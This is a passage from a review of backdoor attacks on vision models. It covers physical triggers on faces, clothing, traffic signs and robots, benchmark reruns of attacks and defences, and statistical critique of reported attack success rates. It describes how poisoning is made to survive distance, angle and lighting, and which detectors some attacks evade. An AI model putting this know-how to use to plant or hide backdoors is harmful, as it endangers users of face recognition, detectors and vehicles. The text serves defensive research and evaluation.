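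*Natural Backdoor Datasets* listed only one defence explicitly designed for physical triggers, and it also concerns faces. Raj, Pal and Arora first presented it at a conference in 2021 and describe it in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025). Much as in Neural Cleanse, the defender first computes a pattern that makes the network assign a given label to clean faces. The pattern may not resemble a real object, so the defender compares it with a collection of accessory pictures, pastes each accessory where it matches best, and measures how often it changes the label.

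They trained 50 networks, each with a different accessory as the trigger, and gave the defender a collection of similar but not identical accessories. For 74% of the networks, the top five suggestions included an accessory of the right type and colour, compared with 56% for a search that pasted every accessory in many places. When the trigger combined two accessories, the figures were 20% and 0%.

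Finding out whether a network has a backdoor at all was harder. At the chosen threshold, the method had a true positive rate of 94% but also flagged half of the clean networks. Raj and colleagues say they tested ten clean and ten poisoned networks, but ten networks cannot give a rate of 94%, so some detail must be missing. They interpret the false alarms as accidental backdoors. Dao and colleagues' pair with the similar glasses makes that plausible, but a defender using this threshold would still reject half of the clean networks.

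The method also requires the defender to guess what kinds of object the attacker might use. For face recognition, *From Detection to Correction* (2025) instead uses models trained on both images and text to look for triggers in the pictures, which might reduce the need for a fixed list of objects. Raj and colleagues used software to paste the accessories into the photographs, both when planting the backdoors and when searching for them, so their results do not show whether the defence can identify an object that someone actually wore.

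## Triggers tested at different distances, angles and lighting, 2021 to 2026

Wenger and colleagues photographed volunteers indoors and outdoors. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) objected that those volunteers faced the camera from a convenient distance. In real use, a person may be far from the camera, turned to one side or badly lit. Xue and colleagues therefore measured the ASR in both easy and difficult conditions, and simulated the difficult ones during training to try to make the backdoor work in them.

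### Five simulated conditions and two real ones

They retrained the last three layers of a face recogniser to recognise 100 people, with 100 training photographs of each. The main trigger was a black square, 6 centimetres wide, on the attacker's forehead. In every round of training, the software left each poisoned picture unchanged with a probability of 50% and otherwise altered it to imitate a real camera:

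- It rescaled the picture to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its size, as if the distance had changed.
- It turned the face by up to 90 degrees, sideways or up and down, as if the camera stood elsewhere.
- It rotated the picture, as if the person had tilted their head.
- It changed the brightness.
- It added random noise of the kind that cameras and image processing introduce.

Xue and colleagues then photographed the attacker in a "simple" scene, with ideal conditions, and in a "complex" one. These are the average ASRs:

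| Trigger | Simple, no simulation | Simple, with simulation | Complex, no simulation | Complex, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on the forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Black-framed glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |
| Square on the chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |

Each figure averages five repetitions, each with a different target person, and each setting has 20 photographs. Each percentage is therefore based on at most 100 results, and fewer independent ones if all five repetitions used the same 20 photographs. Chance still cannot explain the improvement in the complex scene, where the worst repetition with the simulation had an ASR of 60% and the best one without it had 35%.

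The complex scene combines several difficulties, and the paper doesn't report its distances, angles or light levels. The results don't show whether distance or poor light caused the ordinary backdoor to fail, or which of the five simulated changes helped.

The software altered only the poisoned training pictures, so the network could have learned that a tilted, dark or noisy face belongs to the target person, with or without a square. Li and colleagues ruled this out in their own experiment by transforming the clean pictures as well. Photographs of the attacker in the complex scene without the square would have shown whether Xue and colleagues' network needed the square, but they report none. They say that the model's normal performance did not suffer, but they do not give the poisoned model's accuracy on clean pictures.

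In this paper's threat model, the attacker can only contribute data, but altering the poisoned images again in every round requires control of training. An attacker without that control could perhaps submit many altered copies instead, which would raise the poisoning rate.

In a further test with a single target person, 50 poisoned pictures gave an ASR of 90% in the complex scene with the simulation and 15% without it. Those pictures made up about 0.5% of the training set but a third of the pictures labelled with the target's name.

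### What 20 or 50 photographs can show

If that 90% comes from 20 photographs, it means 18 successes, and another 20 photographs could easily have given 15 or 20. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent photographs, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

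The same ASR of 90% can be a rough indication or a precise measurement:

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 8,100 of 9,000 | 89.4% to 90.6% |

The last row is a typical digital test on CIFAR-10, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. A camera test would need about 140 photographs to measure an ASR near 90% to within 5 points, and about 385 to measure it to within 3 points. If the measured physical ASR is 90% on 50 photographs, the true rate could be the same as a digital ASR of 95% or 16 points lower.

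The formula assumes independent photographs, and ten pictures of one person taken a second apart are not independent. If the photographs come in groups of $m$, and $r$ is the correlation between results within a group, the number of independent photographs that would carry the same information is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

This correction matters most for video, where a few minutes of filming produce thousands of frames. (The narrow digital interval has a limit too: it covers the choice of test pictures, but not how much the result would change if someone trained the model again.)

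### When a person disappears from a detector

An object detector returns a box for each object it finds in a picture, with a position, a class such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In a cloaking attack, the trigger makes the box around a person disappear. According to *TransCAB* (2022), a paper on a related attack, this is harder than making a model misclassify an object. One likely reason is that a detector produces many overlapping candidate boxes for each person, and the attack fails if any of them remains.

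To count successes, a tester first has to decide when the detector has found someone. The usual measure of overlap between the true box $A$ and a predicted box $B$ is intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

The overlap is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. The tester sets a minimum overlap and a minimum confidence, and the attack succeeds in a frame if no "person" box around the trigger's wearer reaches both. Raising the minimum confidence makes more people count as undetected without any change to the backdoor, so an ASR means little unless the paper states both minimums.

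The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the denominator. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), which attacks detectors that have no backdoor, divides the number of successfully attacked frames by the number of test frames. Its test videos show two or three people, only one of whom wears the shirt. If a detector missed the wearer in 540 frames of a hypothetical 600-frame video and the one bystander in 30, the ASR would be 90% for the wearer, but 47.5% (570 out of 1,200) if every person in every frame were counted.

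Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues used ordinary T-shirts and hats as triggers in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025). They annotated about 11,800 frames and tested four detectors on 19 videos that varied in movement, distance, angle, lighting and how the cloth folded. When the attacker supplied poisoned data or a finished model, the attack success rate was at or near 100% in most videos. The backdoored detectors still detected people and objects in ordinary pictures as well as a clean detector did.

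One of the four detectors, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. It was more resistant than the single-step detectors when the attacker only supplied data, but not when the attacker ran the training with the same small share of poisoned data. In another test, the victim took a CenterNet detector that already had a backdoor and trained it further for a new task. The average ASR was still 78%.

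Nineteen videos with 11,800 frames average about 620 frames each, or roughly 20 seconds at 30 frames a second. Under the formula above, the frames would be equivalent to about 190 independent photographs if the correlation between frames of the same video were only 0.1, and to 38 if it were 0.5. A very high ASR in most of the 19 videos is still good evidence that the attack works in front of a camera, but the reliability of that evidence depends more on the number of videos, people and places than on the number of frames.

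A smaller experiment shows why the clean detector needs a score too. Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, printed a face on a T-shirt and filmed it with a phone. Their attacker runs the training and uses it to make the detector recognise the trigger under computed noise that hides it. The table gives the lowest and highest share of misses among the three videos in each setting:

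| Setting | Clean detector | Baseline backdoor | Backdoor trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 1.4% to 5.0% | 7.0% to 21.8% | 40.9% to 69.0% |
| Outdoors, sunny | 0.6% to 3.7% | 3.5% to 5.3% | 35.9% to 62.6% |
| Outdoors, rainy | 0.6% to 2.6% | 4.4% to 6.1% | 61.4% to 78.1% |

On the sunny rooftop, the detector with the baseline backdoor missed the wearer in about 5% of cases. This is not clear evidence that the attack worked, because a clean detector sometimes missed the wearer nearly as often (first column). The stronger backdoor clearly worked in every video, but its average success rate was 60%, well below the 81% measured for the same detector on digital pictures without added noise.

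The rainy videos have the highest ASRs, but rain may not be the reason. The videos may also have differed in distance and angle, and there are only three for each setting. To vary one condition at a time, Qian and colleagues built a virtual world with computer-generated people. The ASR there was 100% at 2 metres, 83% at 7 metres and 79% at 12 metres. Turning the person away from the camera lowered the ASR more, to 75% at 30 degrees and 29% at 60 degrees.

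All these virtual results are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each condition was tested on 24 pictures. If so, the 29% would represent seven successes, with a confidence interval of about 15% to 49%. Turning therefore clearly has an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

Qian and colleagues also applied changes in distance, rotation, brightness and noise to the poisoned training pictures, one kind at a time, and got digital attack success rates between 17% and 24%. They conclude that physical attacks on classifiers do not work on detectors. But they did not test the combination of five kinds of change that Xue and colleagues had used.

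Many systems follow people from frame to frame, so a single detection may be enough to notice someone whom the detector misses in most frames. If a detector missed a person in 60% of frames at random, it would miss ten frames in a row only 0.6% of the time. Real misses tend to come in runs, because the person is turned away or in shadow for a while, so the length of those runs is also a useful result. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues extended detector tests to moving cameras, with videos of traffic signs and vehicles filmed from cars and drones.

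### A fluorescent trigger on a traffic sign

A sticker on a road sign is visible before the attack, so someone may remove it. *FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses transparent ink that glows green under an ultraviolet lamp. The attacker poisons the training data with green shapes drawn in software, marks a real sign with the ink, and turns on the lamp to trigger the attack.

They compare the attack with six digital and seven physical ones, but only the first comparison measures success. It covers traffic signs from Germany, Belgium and China and four network designs, with a poisoning rate of 5% for the new attack. These are the average ASRs over the four networks:

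| Attack | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent trigger | 97.1% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| SIG | 99.8% | 98.0% | 93.7% |
| Blended | 96.3% | 98.1% | 97.1% |
| BppAttack | 97.8% | 93.0% | 87.3% |
| COMBAT | 90.0% | 95.2% | 94.9% |
| BadNets | 90.7% | 71.3% | 87.8% |
| FTrojan | 50.3% | 20.9% | 51.5% |

The fluorescent trigger came third on the German and Belgian signs and first on the Chinese ones. Some of the gaps are too small to support a ranking. A later table lists an attack success rate of 94.52% for what appears to be the same German setting on ResNet-18, about three points below the 97.49% in the main comparison.

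FTrojan's averages are also misleading. Its 50% average on German signs combines 100% and 97.7% on two networks with 3.0% and 0.3% on the other two.

Wu and colleagues compare fluorescent ink with seven other physical methods, which use a bomb sticker, a traffic cone, mud, reflective tape, an adversarial patch, a laser beam and infrared light. They compare appearance and practical features, such as whether the trigger is visible in advance or needs careful aiming. They give no ASR for any of the seven, so the comparison does not show that fluorescent ink works better in front of a camera. At least four of the seven (the tape, the patch, the laser and the infrared light) are not backdoor attacks, because they fool models that nobody has tampered with.

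For their own trigger, they put a sign on a tripod on a closed test road. They varied the attack distance from 1 to 4 metres and the angle up to 25 degrees to either side, by day and by night. At 1 and 2 metres, the attack success rate (ASR) was 90% or 100% at every angle. By day, the pattern was not clearly visible at 3 and 4 metres, and they list these results as "N/A". At night, the attack still worked at 3 metres, but at 4 metres the ASR dropped to 50% at one angle.

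The attack worked much better at night, but leaving out the "N/A" cells, where no pattern was visible, reverses the comparison. The remaining cells average about 95% by day and 93% by night. Counting the "N/A" cells as failures lowers the daytime average to about 48%, which is the more useful figure because an attacker who cannot activate the trigger has failed.

Wu and colleagues do not say how many photographs they used per cell, but every result is a multiple of 10%, which would be consistent with ten. With ten photographs, the 95% confidence interval would be 60% to 98% for a result of 90%, and 24% to 76% for a result of 50%. Differences between 90% and 100% would then be too small to show an effect of distance or angle.

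They attribute the daytime failures to the lamp's beam spreading out, which suggests that the lamp's distance from the sign was the limiting factor. It is unclear how far away the camera could be. If it also had to be within 4 metres of the sign, a car at 50 kilometres an hour would cover that distance in less than a third of a second.

A one-minute video provides a useful control. The model recognised the sign before the ink was applied and when the ink wasn't glowing, and misclassified it only under the lamp. But the lamp changes the lighting as well as making the ink glow, and uncoated parts of a sign can reflect a faint purple. The paper reports no tests of the lamp on a sign without ink, or of a clean model on the glowing sign, so the lamplight or the glowing ink could have caused the errors without any backdoor.

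Wu and colleagues ran their defence tests on the digital data sets. Every poisoned model scored below 2 on Neural Cleanse. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 85% after ordinary fine-tuning. Neural Attention Distillation reduced the ASR by at most six percentage points on the German and Belgian signs and slightly raised it on the Chinese ones. Fine-Pruning failed on the German signs but lowered the ASR sharply on the other two sets once it had removed more than 100 neurons.

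The newer repair methods gave mixed results. I-BAU, which makes the model unlearn changes that would mislead it, left these figures alongside FT-SAM, with clean accuracy first and ASR second:

| Repair | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% / 94.5% | 97.0% / 95.3% | 65.8% / 97.5% |
| I-BAU | 94.5% / 12.1% | 94.2% / 82.0% | 43.7% / 85.7% |
| FT-SAM | 95.5% / 0.5% | 95.1% / 93.9% | 59.7% / 76.7% |

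FT-SAM practically removed the backdoor and improved clean accuracy on the German signs, but it had almost no effect on the Belgian signs. A test on only one data set could therefore have led to either conclusion, depending on which was used. The tests include no pre-processing defence and no detector such as STRIP. Nobody photographed the glowing sign again after repairing the model, and a weakened backdoor might fail on camera while still working on clean shapes drawn by software.

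### Robots in a simulator and in a laboratory

Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera pictures and a written instruction and returns movements. *ATAAT* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests backdoors that make such a robot carry out the attacker's action when a chosen object is in view. Chen and colleagues report the share of ordinary tasks that the robot completes and the share of triggered trials in which it performs the attacker's action. They use the second rate to measure the attack's success because the model outputs movements rather than labels. Counting failed tasks would be a poor substitute, since robots often fail without any attack.

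The percentages come from LIBERO, a simulated set of tasks such as picking up a bowl or opening a drawer. A clean model completed 91.5% of the tasks in one group. After an attack that only poisoned the training data, the model completed 88.8% and had an attack success rate (ASR) of 83.5%. A version of the attack in which the attacker fine-tunes the model had an ASR of 72.5% on the same group.

The evidence from a real robot is a figure showing the backdoor reacting to objects and situations such as a green water bottle, a pointing hand, an open drawer and a person wearing a watch. The figure includes no success rate or number of attempts, so it shows that a real scene can activate the backdoor, as Gu and colleagues showed for a classifier with a single stop sign, but not how often this happens. Chen and colleagues also do not say how many simulated trials their percentages are based on.

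The rival attacks did extremely badly in the simulator, for unclear reasons. With a BadNets trigger, the model completed only 4.5% of ordinary tasks, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a conflict between learning the task and learning the backdoor. But when they removed the hidden part of their own trigger and kept only the visible object, the model still completed 88.1%, with an ASR of 3.2%. That experiment used a different group of tasks, but it suggests that a visible trigger alone doesn't necessarily stop the model from completing ordinary tasks, so the rerun of BadNets may have had some other problem.

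The defences were tested against two versions of the attack. In the tests of JPEG compression, noise and Circuit Breakers, the attacker had fine-tuned the model and the task was to pick up a red cup. The two adapted detectors appear to have been tested against the data-poisoning version.

| Defence | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 94.5% | 91.6% |
| Random noise | 94.5% | 87.9% |
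| Circuit Breakers | 94.5% | 45.2% |
| Adapted STRIP | 83.5% | 76.2% |
| Adapted Activation Clustering | 83.5% | 27.1% |

A red cup is large and recognisable without fine detail, so JPEG could hardly have removed it. With 200 trials per condition, the drop from 94.5% to 91.6% could also be chance. Chen and colleagues do not report how many ordinary tasks the robot completed after compression or noise, so readers can't compare the benefit of either defence with any harm to normal performance. They argue that the data-poisoning version should also survive both operations because its visible trigger is an object too, but they give no figures for it.

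The adapted STRIP, which looks for variation in the robot's movements instead of in predicted labels, barely reduced the attack success rate. Circuit Breakers, which interrupts unusual activity inside the model, did much better.

The paper gives two different false positive rates for Activation Clustering. The table lists 18.4% for Activation Clustering and 62.5% for STRIP, but the text swaps them. Activation Clustering cuts the ASR by 56 points, so it might be worth improving if it wrongly flags 18.4% of ordinary behaviour, but a rate of 62.5% would make the robot nearly useless.

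One of the simulated controls would be worth repeating in camera tests. Chen and colleagues put the trigger object, a red cup, in view while the robot carried out an unrelated instruction. The robot completed 92.1% of these tasks, compared with 95.3% without the cup, so the backdoor seldom disturbed it when the cup was in view.

### What a physical test should report

A reader who wants to judge an ASR from a camera, or repeat the measurement, needs the following:

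- The number of photographs, videos or robot trials behind each percentage, and how many people, objects, places and separately trained models they cover. An interval should take into account that frames from one video resemble each other.
- The distances in metres, the angles in degrees and a measured light level, with at least some tests that change only one of them. Cells where the trigger was not visible should count as failures, or the paper should give both averages.
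- The clean model's results on the same photographs.
- The poisoned model's results in the same conditions without the trigger, and with harmless imitations of it, such as another pair of glasses or the lamp without the ink.
- For a detector, the minimum confidence and overlap, whose disappearance counts, and the longest run of missed frames. For a robot, whether success means performing the attacker's action or merely failing the task, and which trials took place outside the simulator.
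- Rival attacks and defences tested on photographs from the same camera, if the paper claims to beat them in the physical setting.

A tester can cover four distances, three angles and two light levels without months of work. These make 24 conditions, and photographing ten people in each, once with the trigger and once without it, takes 480 pictures. The ten triggered photographs in a single condition would give little information about that condition, but a comparison of day with night would have 120 triggered photographs for each. The tester should also report the ASR for each person, because the same ten people appear throughout and the attack might work on eight of them and never on the other two.

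## Benchmarks and reruns under common settings

After ShrinkPad-2, BadNets had an ASR of 15% in one paper and 75% in another, and the two experiments differed in too many ways to tell what caused the gap. A benchmark removes most of these differences by running many attacks and defences with the same code on the same images. Three groups have done this on a large scale: Pang and colleagues with TrojanZoo, Wu and colleagues with BackdoorBench, and Abad, Krček and colleagues in *SoK*, their review of defence papers.

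### What the platforms hold constant

Researchers who test a new attack without a benchmark choose the data set, the network, the poisoning rate, the scores to report and the settings of every rival method. A benchmark fixes these for all methods, so differences between results in the same table should come only from the attack or the defence.

Tuning is the hardest of these to fix. Most defences have settings, such as how many neurons to remove, and the best value depends on the data and the network. A benchmark that keeps the default settings favours defences developed on similar data. Tuning every defence to minimise the ASR is unrealistic, because a real defender has no triggered pictures to measure it with.

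A benchmark also can't put all attacks on equal terms. WaNet was designed for an attacker who controls training, so a rerun must either grant that control or test a weaker version of the attack.

| | TrojanZoo (2020) | BackdoorBench (2024) | *SoK* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and defences available | 12 and 15 | 20 and 32 | 5 and 15 or 16 |
| Attacks and defences in the main experiments | 8 and 12 | 12 and 16 | 5 and 15 or 16 |
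| Data sets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs, small sets from ImageNet and VGGFace2 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs, Tiny-ImageNet | MNIST, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K |
| Network designs | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Pre-processing defences | 3 | None | None |
| Camera tests in the main experiments | None | None | None |

(The list of defences in *SoK* has 16 names, but parts of the text count 15. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet-1K is a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and more than a million pictures.)

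Few independent tests on these platforms have checked claims that a trigger survives shrinking or compression, and none have checked claims that it works in front of a camera.

### TrojanZoo: eight attacks on the same networks

Pang and colleagues trained ten poisoned models for each attack and setting, and tested each model on 100 pairs of clean and triggered pictures. Their attacker usually hands the victim a finished model. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for five of the eight attacks, with the ASR after each defence worked out from the reported reductions:

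| | BadNets | Refool | Latent Backdoor | IMC | ESB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, no defence | 93.3% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ASR, picture shrunk and enlarged | 91.1% | 94.4% | 95.9% | 99.8% | 10.1% |
| ASR, picture redrawn by an autoencoder | 87.3% | 21.2% | 57.4% | 84.0% | 12.2% |
| ASR, Fine-Pruning | 10.4% | 10.7% | 72.4% | 73.1% | 0% |
| Neural Cleanse anomaly index | 3.08 | 2.48 | 2.12 | 1.66 | 0.04 |
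| Triggered pictures caught by STRIP | 7% | 34% | 91% | 99% | 10% |

Latent Backdoor is an attack designed to survive later fine-tuning. The attacker optimises the trigger and the model together in IMC, and adds a small trigger-recognising module to the network in ESB. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from that code.

Shrinking a picture and then enlarging it did almost nothing to BadNets, because the patch ended up back where it started. ShrinkPad can stop BadNets because it moves the patch, which supports Li and colleagues' argument that position matters most for a patch. Shrinking and enlarging also lowered the BadNets model's clean accuracy by 4.5 points, giving a defence effectiveness rate of 0.49, slightly worse than doing nothing. The autoencoder was much better against Refool, but it lowered clean accuracy by about 11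 points.

ESB was the easiest attack to stop with pre-processing because its module responds to an exact pattern, which any small change destroys. Neural Cleanse and STRIP both failed to detect the attack.

Neural Cleanse flags BadNets but misses IMC, whereas STRIP detects nearly every IMC image and hardly any from BadNets. A paper on either attack could therefore claim evasion by testing only the defence that misses it.

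STRIP caught only 7% of the pictures triggered by BadNets, with a false positive rate of 5%, which is little better than flagging pictures at random. If the 7% comes from 100 pictures, its 95% interval is about 3% to 14%. Gao and colleagues had caught all 2,000 of their triggered CIFAR-10 pictures with STRIP, at a false positive rate of 1%. Some detail of the trigger or the training must make a large difference to how well STRIP works.

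Pang and colleagues conclude that attacks with a higher attack success rate (ASR) are easier to filter, but the pattern depends on two attacks, Latent Backdoor and IMC. ESB also had an ASR of 100%, yet STRIP caught only 10% of its images. TrojanNN had an ASR of 99.9% and a detection rate of 13%.

To check whether repairing a model makes it safe, they also retrained a poisoned model with Neural Cleanse's repair method. The repaired model passed Neural Cleanse, but ABS, a defence that looks for neurons able to push pictures into one class, found a working patch for each of the ten classes, with ASRs of about 94% to 95%. Before the repair, ABS had found such a patch only for the real target class. The patches covered the equivalent of about 16 of the picture's 1,024 pixels. Giving a clean model the same retraining would show whether the repair created these weaknesses or whether that kind of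 training produces them in any model.

### BackdoorBench: more poison can make an attack weaker

Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defences at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. They used four data sets and four networks, which makes 15,360 possible combinations, and they report 11,492 tests. Some defences need a type of layer that not every network has, which may account for some of the missing tests. They also left out methods that were hard to reproduce, so their selection favours methods with simple procedures and few settings.

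Besides clean accuracy and ASR, they report robust accuracy, the share of triggered pictures that receive their correct label. They combine it with clean accuracy in the robust improvement rate. With $\Delta_{\text{RA}}$ for the rise in robust accuracy and $\Delta_{\text{CA}}$ for the fall in clean accuracy, it is

$$\text{RIR} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{RA}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{CA}}) + 1}{2}$$

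In the invented example with the mild and destructive image operations, the destructive one had a defence effectiveness rate of 0.64, so it appeared better than doing nothing. Its robust improvement rate is 0.41, compared with 0.84 for the mild operation. The robust improvement rate is closer to how an owner would judge the two operations, because most pictures still get a wrong label after the destructive one.

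One main finding is that raising the poisoning rate can help the defender. Without a defence, more poison generally raises the ASR. But with Fine-Pruning, Neural Attention Distillation or ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the ASR tended to rise at first and then fall sharply as the poisoning rate increased. The clearest example was Anti-Backdoor Learning against the label-consistent attack, where the number of poisoned pictures among the 500 it set aside as suspect went from none at a 5% poisoning rate to all 500 at 10%.

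Wu and colleagues explain that more poison makes poisoned and clean pictures easier to tell apart. The label-consistent attack probably exaggerates this effect because it poisons only the target class, which has 5,000 of the 50,000 training pictures. If the poisoning rate refers to the whole training set, 5% means half of that class and 10% means all of it, which would leave no target-class picture without the trigger. That could also explain why the network's accuracy on the clean pictures used for fine-tuning was 92% at the higher rate, compared with 99% at the lower one. An attacker would have little reason to poison an entire class, but the finding is still a reason to test attacks at more than one rate.

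The benchmark also casts doubt on an assumption behind Anti-Backdoor Learning, that networks learn poisoned pictures faster than clean ones. Wu and colleagues found this for most of the attacks they examined, but the error on BadNets pictures sometimes fell more slowly than the error on clean ones. They suggest this happens because random changes made to pictures during training disturb the small BadNets patch.

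A CIFAR-10 network trained with the patch in the top left corner also reacted to it in the top right, but not in the bottom corners. This seems to conflict with the result for Li and colleagues' Flip defence, which nearly disabled BadNets. Classifiers often train on randomly mirrored pictures, and mirroring after poisoning may explain the pattern because it would show the network the patch on both sides. But the pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100, so this explanation would have to apply only to CIFAR-10.

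Among the older attacks, most defences did well against BadNets, but Blended was hard to remove on all four data sets. Most defences also did worse on Tiny-ImageNet than on the other three. Showing that an attack survives defences better than BadNets on CIFAR-10 is therefore one of the easiest tests to pass.

### Noisy pictures and wrong labels

Ordinary training sets contain blurred pictures and labelling mistakes, which most benchmarks leave out. In *BackdoorMBTI*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a quarter of the training pictures, or changed a quarter of the labels, before poisoning the data. Their platform covers pictures, text and sound, with 17 attacks and seven defences. Pre-processing was the only category of defence it did not yet include.

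They report that wrong labels significantly improved how accurately detectors told poisoned samples from clean ones, but some of this improvement is misleading. In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Activation Clustering rose from 54% to 64%, while the share of poisoned pictures it found fell from 45% to 34%. The reported scores imply that it flagged about 45% of the clean pictures with ordinary labels and 33% with wrong ones. In both cases, it did no better than flagging pictures at random. Its accuracy rose because it flagged fewer pictures, which raises accuracy when about nine in ten are clean.

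Noise could also help the attacker. Fine-tuning reduced WaNet's ASR to 9.0% with ordinary training data and 6.5% with wrong labels, but only to 62.6% with noisy images. Each figure seems to come from a single run. The classifiers were also weak, with a clean accuracy of about 77% on CIFAR-10, compared with more than 90% in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. The results show that noise can change whether a defence appears to work, but they are less reliable evidence of whether noise helps the attacker or the defender.

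### What 183 defence papers tested

Abad and colleagues collected 181 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading conferences on AI and security between 2018 and 2025. They added the papers on STRIP and Fine-Pruning, which had appeared elsewhere, because these were the second and third most popular defences for comparison. The newest of the five most popular defences was Anti-Backdoor Learning, from 2021. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017.

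Most papers used three data sets and between one and five attacks. About 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used ImageNet-1K. *SoK* states in one passage that 73% used only MNIST and CIFAR-10, but this is hard to reconcile with most papers using three data sets.

Fewer than half of the papers reported clean accuracy (48% at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences). More reported attack success rate (ASR), at 65% and 80% respectively. Some of these omissions are harmless, since detectors are evaluated with other scores. But if a paper reports a low ASR for a repair method and omits clean accuracy, the repair could have made the classifier useless on clean images. About 5% of papers reported how long the defence took to run.

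About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). These counts contradict the claim in the introduction to *SoK* that such tests almost never happen, but they don't show how hard the researchers tried to break their own defences.

### About 3,000 reruns

For their own experiments, Abad and colleagues chose the attacks BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation. They used poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, as well as unpoisoned data, and ran every defence with the default settings in its published code. They completed 2,798 experiments, which took more than 170 days of computing time. These totals exclude Neural Cleanse, the related method Unicorn, and runs that timed out.

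These are some of their average results at a poisoning rate of 5%, with clean accuracy first and ASR second:

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Attention Distillation | 61.8% / 20.5% | 0.1% / 50.0% |
| I-BAU | 38.6% / 25.9% | 1.7% / 4.4% |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3% / 17.9% | 14.4% / 11.0% |
| Spectral Signatures | 55.0% / 79.6% | 15.5% / 97.7% |
| SCALE-UP | 61.2% / 78.0% | 19.0% / 87.1% |
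| BadExpert | 82.2% / 87.9% | 76.9% / 69.0% |
| Metasift | 12.2% / 47.5% | 71.1% / 0.5% |

Four clean networks with no defence averaged 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet-1K. Compared with that baseline, most of the defences in the table severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K. BadExpert preserved accuracy, but the attack still worked most of the time.

Neural Attention Distillation's ASR of 50.0% on ImageNet-1K has little to do with the backdoor. With 1,000 classes, a model that gives every image the same label is right about 0.1% of the time. Its ASR is 100% if that label is the target class and 0% otherwise. Neural Attention Distillation and another defence, Reback, both have a clean accuracy of 0.1%, and their average ASRs include 42.9%, 57.1% and 62.5%. These match 3/7, 4/7 and 5/8, as they would if some of the broken models always chose the target class and the others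 never did. Even with no poisoned data, the average ASR was 50.0% for Neural Attention Distillation and 62.5% for Reback.

Another reason for caution about SCALE-UP, which is a detector, is that its high ASR may cover only the pictures it fails to filter out. The ASR would then not show how many pictures the detector stopped. Abad and colleagues explain the high ASR by noting that the backdoor still works on the pictures that get through.

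Abad and colleagues single out Metasift, which tries to select a clean part of the training data, as the only defence that works on ImageNet-1K. A defender who tested it first on CIFAR-100 would have rejected it, because its clean accuracy there was 12.6% even with no poisoned data. The cause of this difference is unclear. A small clean subset might be too little to train a CIFAR-100 classifier, but then it should also be too little for ImageNet-1K, unless those networks had already learned the task from other data. If they had, the low ASR on ImageNet-1K would be weaker evidence for Metasift's method of selection.

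The ASR after a defence should also be compared with the ASR with no defence. On CIFAR-100, the ASR with no defence averaged only about 43% for WaNet and 59% for Blended across the four networks, so a defence that leaves WaNet with an ASR of 40% has barely reduced it. AdvDoor and Narcissus hardly worked on MNIST or ImageNet-1K, so only the CIFAR-100 runs test defences against them. In those runs, Metasift and another defence, AIBD, reduced the ASR of Narcissus only by cutting clean accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace did better, with an ASR of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%.

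To measure how consistent a defence is across data sets, Abad and colleagues propose the mean absolute difference score. For each experiment $e$ they take the average ASR over the data sets, $\mu_e$, and then average the distances from it. With $E$ experiments and $D$ data sets, the score is

$$\text{MADS} = \frac{1}{E\,D}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left|\text{ASR}_{e,i}-\mu_e\right|$$

The score is the average distance between a defence's ASR on each data set and its mean ASR across them, and lower is better. A defence with ASRs of 10%, 20% and 60% on three data sets has a mean of 30%, distances of 20, 10 and 30 points, and a score of 20. A defence that leaves the ASR at 90% on all three gets a perfect score of 0, and the score does not include clean accuracy, so it is informative only for defences that already work. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the best scores, but the first two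 left the ImageNet classifier almost useless and PDB failed to run on that data set.

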